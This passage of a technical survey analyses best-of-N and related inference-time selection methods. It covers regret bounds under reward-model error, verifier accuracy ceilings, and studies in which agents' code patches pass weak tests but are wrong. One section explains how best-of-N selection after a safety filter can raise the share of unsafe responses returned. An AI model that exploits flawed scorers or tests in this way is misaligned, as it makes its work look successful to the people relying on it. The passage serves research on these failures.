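where R_max is the largest possible reward. Pushing a response above the cap costs R_max per unit of probability and can raise the average score by no more than that, so the policy has no reason to exceed the cap. It therefore makes the highest-scoring responses exactly M times as likely, until its probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as drawing from the base policy's top 1/M of responses by score.

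The algorithm is correspondingly simple: draw N responses, keep the N/M with the highest scores (rounding up), and return one of them at random. Theorem 5 gives

regret ≲ E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + M·ε_pw + 1/N

Only the last term depends on N, so more draws never weaken the guarantee. In the three-response example with M = 2, the variant chooses from the top half of responses, of which 99 percent are good, and its win rate approaches 75 percent as N grows. With M = 100, half of the top 1 percent are overrated, and the win rate approaches only 62 percent. M therefore needs tuning, just as N does in ordinary best-of-N. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a designer does not need protection at large N.

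### A case where the χ² penalty does worse

Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² method of Huang and colleagues, even with the best β, can have a win-rate regret arbitrarily many times as large as that of their own variant. The following numbers fit their construction.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.05 |
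| Overrated | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The top tenth by score contains the good response and the overrated one, so the variant with M = 10 returns the overrated one 0.1 percent of the time, for a regret of 0.00095. At its best β, about 0.005, the χ² method gives the overrated response 20 times the weight of the good one and returns the overrated one 2 percent of the time, for a regret of 0.019. If the good response scored only 0.0001, the χ² method could do no better than a random draw, with a regret of 0.45, while the variant's regret would stay at 0.00095.

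This failure is consistent with the χ² method's guarantee. The pairwise error in the table is only 0.0002, but the mean-squared error is 0.315, because the scores of the ordinary and good responses are far too low. With C = 10, √(C·ε²) is about 1.8, so the squared-error bound is too large to guarantee anything. The failure also depends on the scale of the scores. Converting them to percentiles first, as Aminian and colleagues do in their analysis of soft best-of-N, would reduce the χ² method's regret to about 0.001.

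### Good rankings with low expected reward

In the other direction, a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high expected reward. The two-group example shows this after a small change.

| Letters | Probability under π_ref | Score | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All others | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

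The reward model correctly ranks groups A and B above all the other letters. Its only failure is that it doesn't separate A from B, which affects one pair in 5,000. Each such pair counts as half an error, so ε_pw is 0.0001.

Any method's average true rewards in the two worlds add up to at most 1.1, so its average is at most 0.55 in at least one of them. A comparator that returns only responses from the better group averages 1, so the regret in that world is at least 0.45. But a method that chooses the two groups equally often wins 99 percent of comparisons with the base policy, and the comparator wins 99.5 percent, so the regret in win rate is only 0.005. The squared-error theory does account for the possible loss of true reward, since ε is 0.064 and C is 100, which makes √(C·ε²) equal to 0.64.

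Sriraman and Block's own proof, Proposition 3, uses unbounded true rewards. Multiplying them all by a large number makes the regret as large as desired without changing the pairwise error. If rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the regret in their construction would shrink along with the pairwise error for a fixed M. The two-group version shows that the problem does not require huge rewards.

A small squared error also doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error. Suppose half of the responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.005, the rest have a true reward of 1, and each score is randomly 0.01 too high or too low. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the pairwise error is at least 6 percent. Most of these misrankings are between responses of nearly equal quality, so they barely affect the expected reward.

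### Whether the two analyses conflict

The two theories agree when every answer is either right or wrong. If the base policy is right with probability p, a method that is right with probability q has a win rate of ½(1 − p) + ½q against it, so regret in win rate is half the regret in expected reward. Huang and colleagues had already found that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in this case.

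When rewards are graded, maximizing win rate differs from maximizing expected reward. A method that already returns responses from the top 1 percent can gain at most one percentage point in win rate by finding better ones, but its expected reward can rise much further if the very best response has a far higher reward than the others. Best-of-N can therefore be near-optimal for win rate but suboptimal for expected reward with the same reward model.

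Sriraman and Block acknowledge no formal contradiction exists, but they call the suboptimality of best-of-N "an artifact of the assumptions". That description is too strong for a designer who cares how much better one response is than another. They cite tuned best-of-N's strong results in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but the main tasks there had right or wrong answers, so both theories predict those results. Sriraman and Block's paper has no experiments that could show which theory better describes open-ended requests. They leave open whether a single theory could cover both objectives.

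Their main results also measure win rate against the base policy, whereas chat benchmarks often use a stronger model as the opponent. They extend the guarantees to any opponent that is at most L times as likely as the base policy to produce any given response, but the pairwise-error term becomes L times as large. A strong opponent may often write responses that the base policy almost never produces, which would make L huge and the guarantee useless.

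### Whether a true reward exists

For some tasks, the true reward is clearly a number. *Privacy Without Regret*, which keeps squared error and expected reward, gives correctness under a proof checker and agreement with human preferences as examples of a true reward. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical reward for preferences is meaningful beyond the ranking it produces, because nobody observes the numbers.

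The usual way to get numbers from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp( r*(y′) − r*(y) ))

Under this model, how often people choose one response over another determines the difference between the two responses' rewards, and only a shared constant remains arbitrary. The model's predictions can fail. For example, it predicts that if people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, they prefer A to C about 78 percent of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that without assuming such a model, the only evaluation preference data supports is a win rate, possibly with an increasing function applied to each preference probability. Their proof requires an evaluation to favour the preferred response in any single comparison and to weight responses by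 how often the language model produces them. Their win rate distinguishes a response that 51 percent of people prefer from one that 99 percent prefer, while Sriraman and Block's counts both as full wins.

The learned scores can also depend on how developers collect the data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies comparisons in which the preferred response is the best of N draws. When the rejected response comes from a separate draw, the learned scores depend on N and the base distribution but keep the underlying ranking. This supports the view that the ranking is more trustworthy than the distances between scores.

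*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that choice frequencies measure how widely people agree, not how much the difference between responses matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum instead assume that a developer has consistent preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes. By a standard result in decision theory, such preferences determine a numerical reward up to the choice of zero point and unit.

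Five people gave more than 25,000 answers about how much they would pay to replace one response with another. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. This suggests that people can report the strength of a preference with some consistency. However, nobody paid the amounts they stated, and a test of predicting those amounts favours the model trained on them.

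Strength of preference matters for selection because a method usually has to choose under uncertainty. A ranking alone cannot settle whether to return a letter that is certainly second best or one that is equally likely to be the best or the worst. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a similar problem for a model that must use one strategy for three questions it cannot tell apart. In a version of their example, strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C has the highest total, 2.3, but a standard voting rule that adds up rankings picks A, which totals 2. Zhao and colleagues accept that such values may be impossible to measure, but argue that any discussion of an optimal model has to assume they exist.

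A group's preferences may not even form a ranking. Suppose a third of users rank three letters A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No numerical reward can reproduce this cycle, so there is no r* from which to define the win rate.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, analyse selection without any numerical reward. Their preference model estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, and ε is its root-mean-square error over pairs from the base policy. Their method, Best-of-Nash, compares all pairs among N samples and finds a random mixture that no other mixture of those samples beats more than half the time, according to the preference model. In the example of the cycle, an accurate preference model would lead it to return each letter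 a third of the time. They measure regret as twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's true win rate exceeds ½, and prove that for large enough N

regret ≤ 3·ε·C_uni

C_uni is the largest coverage coefficient that any policy can have, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the base policy's rarest response. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order, so an imperfect preference model limits selection even when no true reward exists. For three equally likely letters and ε = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.45. For a language model that can write billions of letters, C_uni is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

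## Verifiers that say only right or wrong

Many checkers are *verifiers*, which accept or reject an answer instead of giving it a graded score. A unit-test suite, for example, runs a program on chosen inputs and accepts it only if every output matches the expected one. With a verifier, the loss of true reward is given by an exact formula and can be much smaller than the general barrier suggests.

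### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a designer draws answers to one prompt until the verifier accepts one, and returns that answer. Three probabilities determine how often it is right:

- the *base accuracy* p, the chance that the base policy's answer is right
- the *true-positive rate* τ, the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer
- the *false-positive rate* f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer

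A single draw is both right and accepted with probability τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The designer discards rejected draws, and the next draw is independent of them. The returned answer is therefore a random accepted answer, so

accuracy = τp / ( τp + f(1 − p) )

With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the accuracy is 0.82 if p is 0.2 and 0.49 if p is 0.05. The formula does not include the number of draws, so a larger budget only makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the accuracy for at most N draws, counting a batch with no accepted answer as a failure. This accuracy is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts a random draw.

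| Draws allowed | Accuracy if p = 0.2 | Accuracy if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| no limit | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The ceiling, expressed as odds, is the base policy's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f. For this verifier, τ/f is 18. If p is 0.05, halving f raises the ceiling from 0.49 to 0.65, while raising τ to 1 raises it only to 0.51. A verifier with τ = 0.09 and f = 0.005 has the same ceiling for every p but needs ten times as many draws to reach it.

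More draws cannot help on a problem where τ is zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verifiers that language models write for agents' tasks. In one batch of 222, between 68 and 75 verifiers, depending on the condition, rejected every test case, including the right ones, so τ was zero for them. These verifiers produced more than 93 percent of all false rejections.

### Why the squared-error bound is looser

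To compare the ceiling with the barrier, count acceptance as a score of 1, rejection as 0, and a right answer as a true reward of 1. The squared error is then 1 whenever the verdict is wrong. For p = 0.2,

ε² = p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)f = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06

The comparator is the base policy restricted to right answers, so C = 1/p = 5. The barrier's scale is √(5 × 0.06), or 0.55, but the actual loss is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If p is 0.05, the barrier's scale is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1, and the actual loss is 0.51.

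Part of the gap comes from the size of the errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows for an error of 0.55 on every right answer and no error on wrong ones, which also gives ε² = 0.2 × 0.55² = 0.06. A right-or-wrong verdict can only be off by 0 or 1, so the same ε² allows far fewer mistakes.

The rest of the gap arises because false rejections make up a third of ε² here but, with unlimited draws, cost only computation. If ε² consisted entirely of false acceptances, the loss would be

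Cε² / (1 + Cε²) = 0.3/1.3 = 0.23

This is the largest loss possible for a verifier with this ε², and the same formula applies whenever ε² is smaller than p. When Cε² is small, the loss is about Cε², the square of the barrier's scale. If Cε² = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.01, while the barrier's scale is 0.1. The two results are compatible because the barrier's hard cases use graded rewards, such as letters worth 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, which can't occur when every answer is either right or wrong.

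### False acceptances in programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were correct. One problem asked for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted them to whole numbers, and the original tests missed this error because their lists contained only whole numbers.

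The researchers drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and calculated the share of accepted programs that were right. This share was lower for weaker models. For some, it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not match that accuracy however many programs were drawn. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. Fewer than 90 percent of accepted programs were right on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems in the analysis.

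Extra draws can also do harm if returning a wrong program is worse than returning none. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58 percent of problems are easy, where a sampled program is right with probability p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The accuracy ceiling is therefore 0.96 on easy problems but only 0.37 on hard ones. Resampling until a program passes the tests raises overall accuracy from 0.56 to only 0.72.

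After two rejections, the chance that the problem is easy has fallen from 58 percent to 3 percent. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average. In the paper's experiments with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best limit was five attempts or fewer when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to attempt the problem at all.

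Iyengar reanalysed data from Stroebl and colleagues and found that f, the chance that a wrong program passes, rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive" rate to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the wrong ones are more likely to pass. A designer therefore has to measure f again after changing the base policy.

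Later work with stronger models found that the ceiling depends heavily on the tests. Good tests let few incorrect programs pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 program repairs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and submitted them to the contest site's own judge, which rejected only four.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, are weaker. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and about 20 percent of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents were rejected. The best agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined patches by Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the original tests on 85.0 percent of the tasks. A language model then searched for new tests that the reference patch would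 pass but Claude's patch would fail. This search overturned nearly a third of the passes, leaving successful patches for only 58.2 percent of the tasks.

Some of these patches may differ from the reference patch without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier audit that flagged 260 of 877 passing patches for behaving differently from the reference. The auditors inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

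A proof checker can bring f close to zero, but only relative to a formal specification of what the program should do. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, it produced a verified patch that passed the tests on about 94 percent of tasks. When the model had to write its own specification, its success rate was no better than the original 85 percent. In a separate test, only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. The rest usually left out part of the required behaviour, so a program could satisfy them and still be wrong.

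### Choosing how strict to be

Some verifiers compute a score and accept any answer above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both τ and f. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots τ against f for every threshold. The ceiling depends on τ/f, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the threshold's point on the curve. A higher threshold therefore raises the ceiling only if it makes this line steeper.

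Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but it returns answers with higher scores as N grows. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accuracy of best-of-N with unlimited draws depends on the slope of the ROC curve near the origin. In the earlier examples, this slope is infinite for bell-curve errors, 2.7 for Laplace errors and 1 for Student's t errors, so their accuracies approach different limits.

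Resampling with an ever stricter threshold reaches the same limit, but it makes better use of a fixed budget if higher-scoring answers are more often right. For example, resampling until an answer scores in the top tenth takes ten draws on average and always returns an answer from the top tenth, whereas best-of-10 does so only 65 percent of the time. Dorner et al. also prove that results at small budgets generally cannot predict accuracy at large ones, because a small batch rarely contains the extreme scores that determine the slope near the origin.

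The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In Iyengar's analysis of software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent when the agent had only one attempt, because it rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

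Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, combine the ROC curve with coverage in one formula. Their comparator is the most accurate policy whose coverage coefficient is at most a chosen limit β. If β is at least 1/p, this comparator is always right. If β is smaller, its accuracy is

p + √( p(1 − p)(β − 1) )

The selection method has to respect the same limit, so when β is small it sometimes returns a rejected answer to stay close to the base policy. It aims for the distribution that would be best if every verdict were correct. Its loss relative to the comparator is then

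loss = (comparator's accuracy − p) · (1 − α·J)

where J = τ − f, known as *Youden's index*, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The factor α depends on β, p and the acceptance rate s. For p = 0.2 and τ = 0.9, the formula gives these losses:

| Limit β | Comparator's accuracy | Loss if f = 0.05 | Loss if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
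| 4 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

At first, the loss grows with √(β − 1), because the comparator gains more than the method from each increase in β. Once β exceeds 1/p, the comparator is always right. If the verifier accepts a share s of all answers that is smaller than p, as it does when f = 0.01, the method can still narrow the gap slightly until β reaches 1/s, here about 5.3, and it returns only accepted answers. The loss then stays at 1 minus the ceiling on resampling. Mukherjee and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments with two Qwen3 models, though their theory assumes that the designer knows s.

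### Asking the verifier again

When no tests are available, developers often use a language model as the verifier, but it may accept many wrong answers, especially plausible ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on natural-language reasoning questions, verifiers rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers from the strongest model tested. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or from models of the same family. Resampling therefore gained the most accuracy when the verifier came from a different family.

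A developer can spend more computation on each verdict by querying the verifier k times and taking the majority. Like averaging repeated scores, this reduces independent mistakes but not recurring ones, and it can make recurring ones more frequent.

Iyengar gives each answer its own probability of acceptance on any one call. As k grows, the majority vote accepts nearly every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every answer below it. Let T_k and F_k be the true-positive and false-positive rates of the majority vote. With unlimited draws, k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

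F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

In one of Iyengar's examples, the verifier accepts 60 percent of wrong answers with probability 0.75 and the other 40 percent with probability 0.05. A single call has a false-positive rate of 0.47, and unlimited calls raise it to 0.60. If the verifier always accepts 90 percent of right answers and never accepts the rest, repeated calls don't change its true-positive rate. When p is 0.4, they therefore lower the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.50.

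Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, choosing one of eight language-model judges at random for each call. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one call to nine raised the overall false-positive rate from 0.507 to 0.534 and the true-positive rate from 0.931 to 0.955, and accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls lowered the false-positive rate by a quarter and, with 64 answers per question, raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

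The best split of a budget between answers and verdicts therefore differed between the two benchmarks. The next table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best split in hindsight when a verdict used as much of the budget as an answer. The fitted plan used answers of known correctness to a separate half of the questions.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
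| Nine verdicts per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Plan fitted to labelled answers | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The ceiling also implies that a designer should stop drawing answers to a problem once the verifier accepts one, because more draws cannot improve the expected accuracy. Iyengar calculated that, on a set of programming contest problems, moving the saved computation to unsolved problems would raise the success rate by about 0.6 points.

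Using the extra calls to look for specific errors can be more effective than repeating the same question. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of checking proofs for problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Both used 16 votes, with a threshold intended to reject at most 5 percent of valid proofs. Voting on whole proofs caught none of the 58 wrong ones, because some valid proofs in the calibration set had received all 16 votes for rejection and no usable threshold met the target. The other method first proposed specific errors and then voted on whether each was real and serious. It caught 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and rejected two of 50 valid ones.

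### Safety filters followed by best-of-N

Some systems use a verifier as a first stage. For example, a safety filter removes the responses it judges unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring response from the rest. Because of this ranking, the outcome depends on N, the number of responses drawn. If the system instead picked at random among the responses that pass the filter, N would not change how often it picked an unsafe one.

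Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this combination in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In their simplest example, 39 percent of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1 percent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60 percent. The unsafe responses have lower true rewards, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as spread out. The system returns an unsafe response 2.3 percent of the time with one draw and 99.96 percent with 8,192 draws.

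They prove that this can happen even when both models are accurate on average. As in the three-response example, the cause is a rare response that outscores the rest. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores all the safe ones, about 46,000 draws make an unsafe choice 99 percent likely.

The effect was much smaller in an experiment with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to decide which were really unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of chosen responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1 percent at N = 1 to 13.4 percent at N = 256. With the same responses and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8 percent. Skywork tended to rank safe responses above the unsafe ones that the filter had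 missed.

Limiting how far selection departs from the filtered responses also limits the damage. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass, and let C(π) be the coverage coefficient of the final policy, measured against the base policy restricted to responses that pass. Then

| P(π returns an unsafe response) − κ | ≤ √( (C(π) − 1) · κ(1 − κ) )

In the simple example, κ is 0.025. A policy with a coefficient of 5 returns an unsafe response at most 34 percent of the time, however many responses it draws. A pessimistic method with a χ² penalty, like the one described earlier, satisfies such a limit. It is not always safer in practice, because the penalty also weakens the influence of a reward model that ranks safe responses higher. With Skywork and 256 draws, Wachi and colleagues found that the pessimistic method chose unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time and best-of-N 6.8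 percent.

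## Submitting several answers or learning more about the true reward

In the two-group example, drawing more letters never reveals which group is lawful, so a method that returns one letter may lose 0.354. If the method can submit two letters, one from each group, and a lawyer picks the lawful one, the loss disappears because the lawyer supplies information about the true reward that the reward model lacks. Such information can also come from labels used earlier to train the reward model, or from later checks on a system in use.

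### When the best of several answers counts

Pass@k benchmarks let a system submit k answers to a problem and count the problem as solved if any of them is right. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, study how the barrier changes in this setting. They assume that one response, y*, is the best and has a true reward of 1. Regret is now

regret = 1 − E[ max_{i ≤ k} r*(x, yᵢ) ]

As in the analysis of beam search, C is 1 divided by the base probability of y*, and ε_opt is the reward model's error on y*.

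Their lower bound extends the two-group example to M answers that look alike. Each has a base probability of 1/C and a score of 1. One of them has a true reward of 1, and the other M − 1 have a true reward of 1 − δ. All other responses have a score and a true reward of 0. The overrated answers account for the whole mean-squared error, so

(M − 1)·δ²/C = ε², which gives δ = √(C·ε²/(M − 1))

A method that submits k answers misses the best one in at least M − k of the M possible cases. Its average regret over these cases is therefore at least

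((M − k)/M) · √(C·ε²/(M − 1))

Setting M = 2k gives a bound of order √(C·ε²/k). When k is larger, it takes more lookalikes to defeat the submissions, so the same total error allows only a smaller gap δ. For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.25 with one submission to 0.09 with four and 0.045 with 16.

Two common methods can do much worse than this. Best-of-N submits the k highest-scoring answers. If the reward model overrates 2k rare answers, a large batch will probably contain at least k of them, and Best-of-N will submit only those. The regret can then be of order √(N·ε²/k), which grows with N. Majority voting submits the k most frequent answers, which may all be mediocre answers that the base policy writes more often than the best one. In the hard case of Di and colleagues, majority voting loses about half the reward scale even when the reward model is perfect.

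Best-of-Majority combines the two methods:

1. Draw N responses and count how often each one occurs.
2. Discard every response that makes up less than a share α of the draws.
3. Score the remaining responses with the reward model.
4. Submit the k with the highest scores, or all of them if fewer than k remain.

With α = 3/(4C) and enough draws, y* almost certainly survives the second step, and every survivor has a base probability of at least 1/(4C). Let Δᵢ be the size of the reward model's error on the i-th submission. The submissions cannot contribute more than ε² to the mean-squared error, so

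(1/(4C)) · Σᵢ Δᵢ² ≤ Σᵢ π_ref(yᵢ | x) · Δᵢ² ≤ ε²

The smallest of the k errors is therefore at most 2·√(C·ε²/k). If y* is not among the submissions, all k of them score at least as high as y*, which scores at least 1 − ε_opt. The submission with the smallest error then has a true reward close to that score. Including the chance that the second step goes wrong, the result is

regret ≤ ε_opt + 2·√(C·ε²/k) + 5C·exp(−N/(32C))

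Extra draws shrink only the last term. For C = 25, ε = 0.01 and k = 4, the middle term is 0.05, and about 7,500 draws reduce the last term to 0.01.

The frequency threshold is a form of pessimism, because it removes the rare answers that the reward model can overrate most. In the three-response example, C is 2 and α is 0.375, so the overrated response, with a base probability of 0.005, almost never passes the threshold. Best-of-Majority then returns the good response nearly every time, even with k = 1. But if the good response were as rare as the overrated one, any threshold low enough to keep it would also keep the overrated one.

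The term ε_opt does not shrink as k grows, and Di and colleagues prove that no method can avoid it when C is at least 2k. The earlier example with 100 groups of letters shows why. The reward model scores every group 0.5, but one unknown group is worth 1, so ε_opt is 0.5. If the good group is chosen at random, submitting letters from ten groups instead of one lowers the average regret only from 0.495 to 0.45. A few extra submissions therefore help much more when the reward model overrates other answers than when it underrates the best one. Either kind of loss disappears when k is large enough to submit every plausible answer. At most 4C/3 answers can pass the threshold, so for C = 25, a designer with 33 submissions doesn't need a reward model.

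Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so the experiments grouped solutions to maths problems by final answer and averaged the scores within each group. This doesn't work for letters to a landlord, which have no final answer. The threshold also depends on C, which a designer usually doesn't know.

Di and colleagues tested 4-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, using AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model and allowing k submissions per problem, with k from one to ten. With the larger model, Best-of-Majority solved more MATH-500 problems than best-of-N and majority voting at every k. On GSM8K and AIME24, it led when k was small and otherwise roughly matched the better of the other two methods. With the smaller model, Best-of-Majority matched best-of-N on GSM8K and outperformed it on MATH-500 and AIME24. On AIME24, which contains harder contest problems, best-of-N tended to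 get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady.

### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Several submissions make better use of a given reward model, while more labels can reduce its error. When the labels are comparisons, training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties how often people prefer a response to differences in reward. The developer chooses the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means maximizing the average of

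log( 1 / (1 + exp( r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_preferred) )) )

If 75 of 100 people prefer the first letter in a pair, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(75/25), or 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23. With 10,000 people, the standard error would be 0.023. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

If all 100 people prefer the first letter, the fit keeps improving as the difference between their scores grows, so the votes show which letter ranks higher but not by how much. Pukdee and colleagues find a similar problem when developers compare the best response in a batch with the worst or a random one from the same batch. These preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training on them pushes the scores of better and worse responses apart. The Bradley–Terry model becomes a better approximation as the batch grows.

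No developer can collect 100 votes on every pair of responses, so the value of a label depends on how much the developer can learn from it about other responses. Aouad and colleagues assume that a label gives no information about responses outside the data, and they use M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. With exact labels, 600 comparisons are enough to rank 34 responses, and the best of 34 draws from a bell curve is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, the best of 774 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Noisy labels are also enough when there are many responses, because each response's share of wins can then be used to identify one of the best.

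### From labels to guaranteed reward

Labels are worth more if the true reward follows a pattern that the reward model can learn. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse numerical labels, such as ratings, for several responses to each prompt. Suppose that the reward model is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, and that the noise in each label has variance σ². With N labels, the mean-squared error is then roughly

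ε² ≈ ε_class² + σ²·d/N

where ε_class² is the mean-squared error of the best weighted sum. It is zero if some weighted sum equals the true reward. Otherwise it remains however many labels the developer collects. The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic method has a regret of at most 2·√((C − 1)·ε²), where C is now an average over prompts. As an example, the table shows the average true reward that the method guarantees when d = 100, σ² = 0.25, C = 25 and the comparator's average true reward is 0.9.

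| Labels N | ε if ε_class = 0 | Guaranteed reward | ε if ε_class = 0.01 | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.41 | 0.051 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.79 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.80 |

The limits of the model class barely matter at 10,000 labels but account for most of the remaining loss beyond a million. Here ε² is an average over prompts, so the guarantee also holds only on average. It excludes any error shared by all responses to the same prompt, since such an error cannot affect which response the method selects.

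A better training method cannot remove either source of loss in the worst case. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of |F| reward functions, Lee and colleagues prove that every learner has a hard case with an expected regret of at least

(1/48) · ( √(C·ε_class²) + √(C·log₂|F|/N) )

The first term has the same form as the barrier, and more labels do not reduce it. A richer class can lower ε_class but raises log₂|F|, so it needs more labels. The result applies even to learners that choose a policy without first fitting a function from the class. The bound's constant is small, so with C = 25, ε_class = 0.01, log₂|F| = 100 and a million labels, the bound is only about 0.002. The number of prompts in the hard case also grows with N, so the result does not rule out success on a fixed set of prompts with unlimited labels.

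### Fitting ratings or differences

Part of the misfit may come from something irrelevant to choosing between responses, such as how easy the prompt is. Lee and colleagues construct a case where this leads a reward model to prefer the worse response, however many labels it has. In the letter example, suppose a firm letter is always better than a polite one by 0.125, but both kinds do far better with a reasonable landlord than with a stubborn one.

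| Letter | True reward, reasonable landlord | True reward, stubborn landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Polite | 0.75 | 0 |

Reasonable and stubborn landlords are equally common. The base policy writes a firm letter 25 percent of the time to a reasonable landlord and 75 percent of the time to a stubborn one. As a result, firm letters have an average rating of 0.31 and polite ones 0.56. The class contains two reward functions, and neither distinguishes between the landlords. One gives firm letters 0.125 and polite letters 0, which is the correct difference. The other gives each kind of letter its average rating, 0.31 for firm and 0.56 for polite.

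A developer who fits the ratings directly will choose the second function, because its mean-squared error is 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the first. Selection then returns polite letters and loses 0.125. More labels make this outcome more certain. A developer who instead fits the differences between ratings of letters to the same landlord will choose the first function, which matches every difference exactly. This fails only if no prompt in the data has letters of both kinds, which has a probability below 1 percent with ten prompts.

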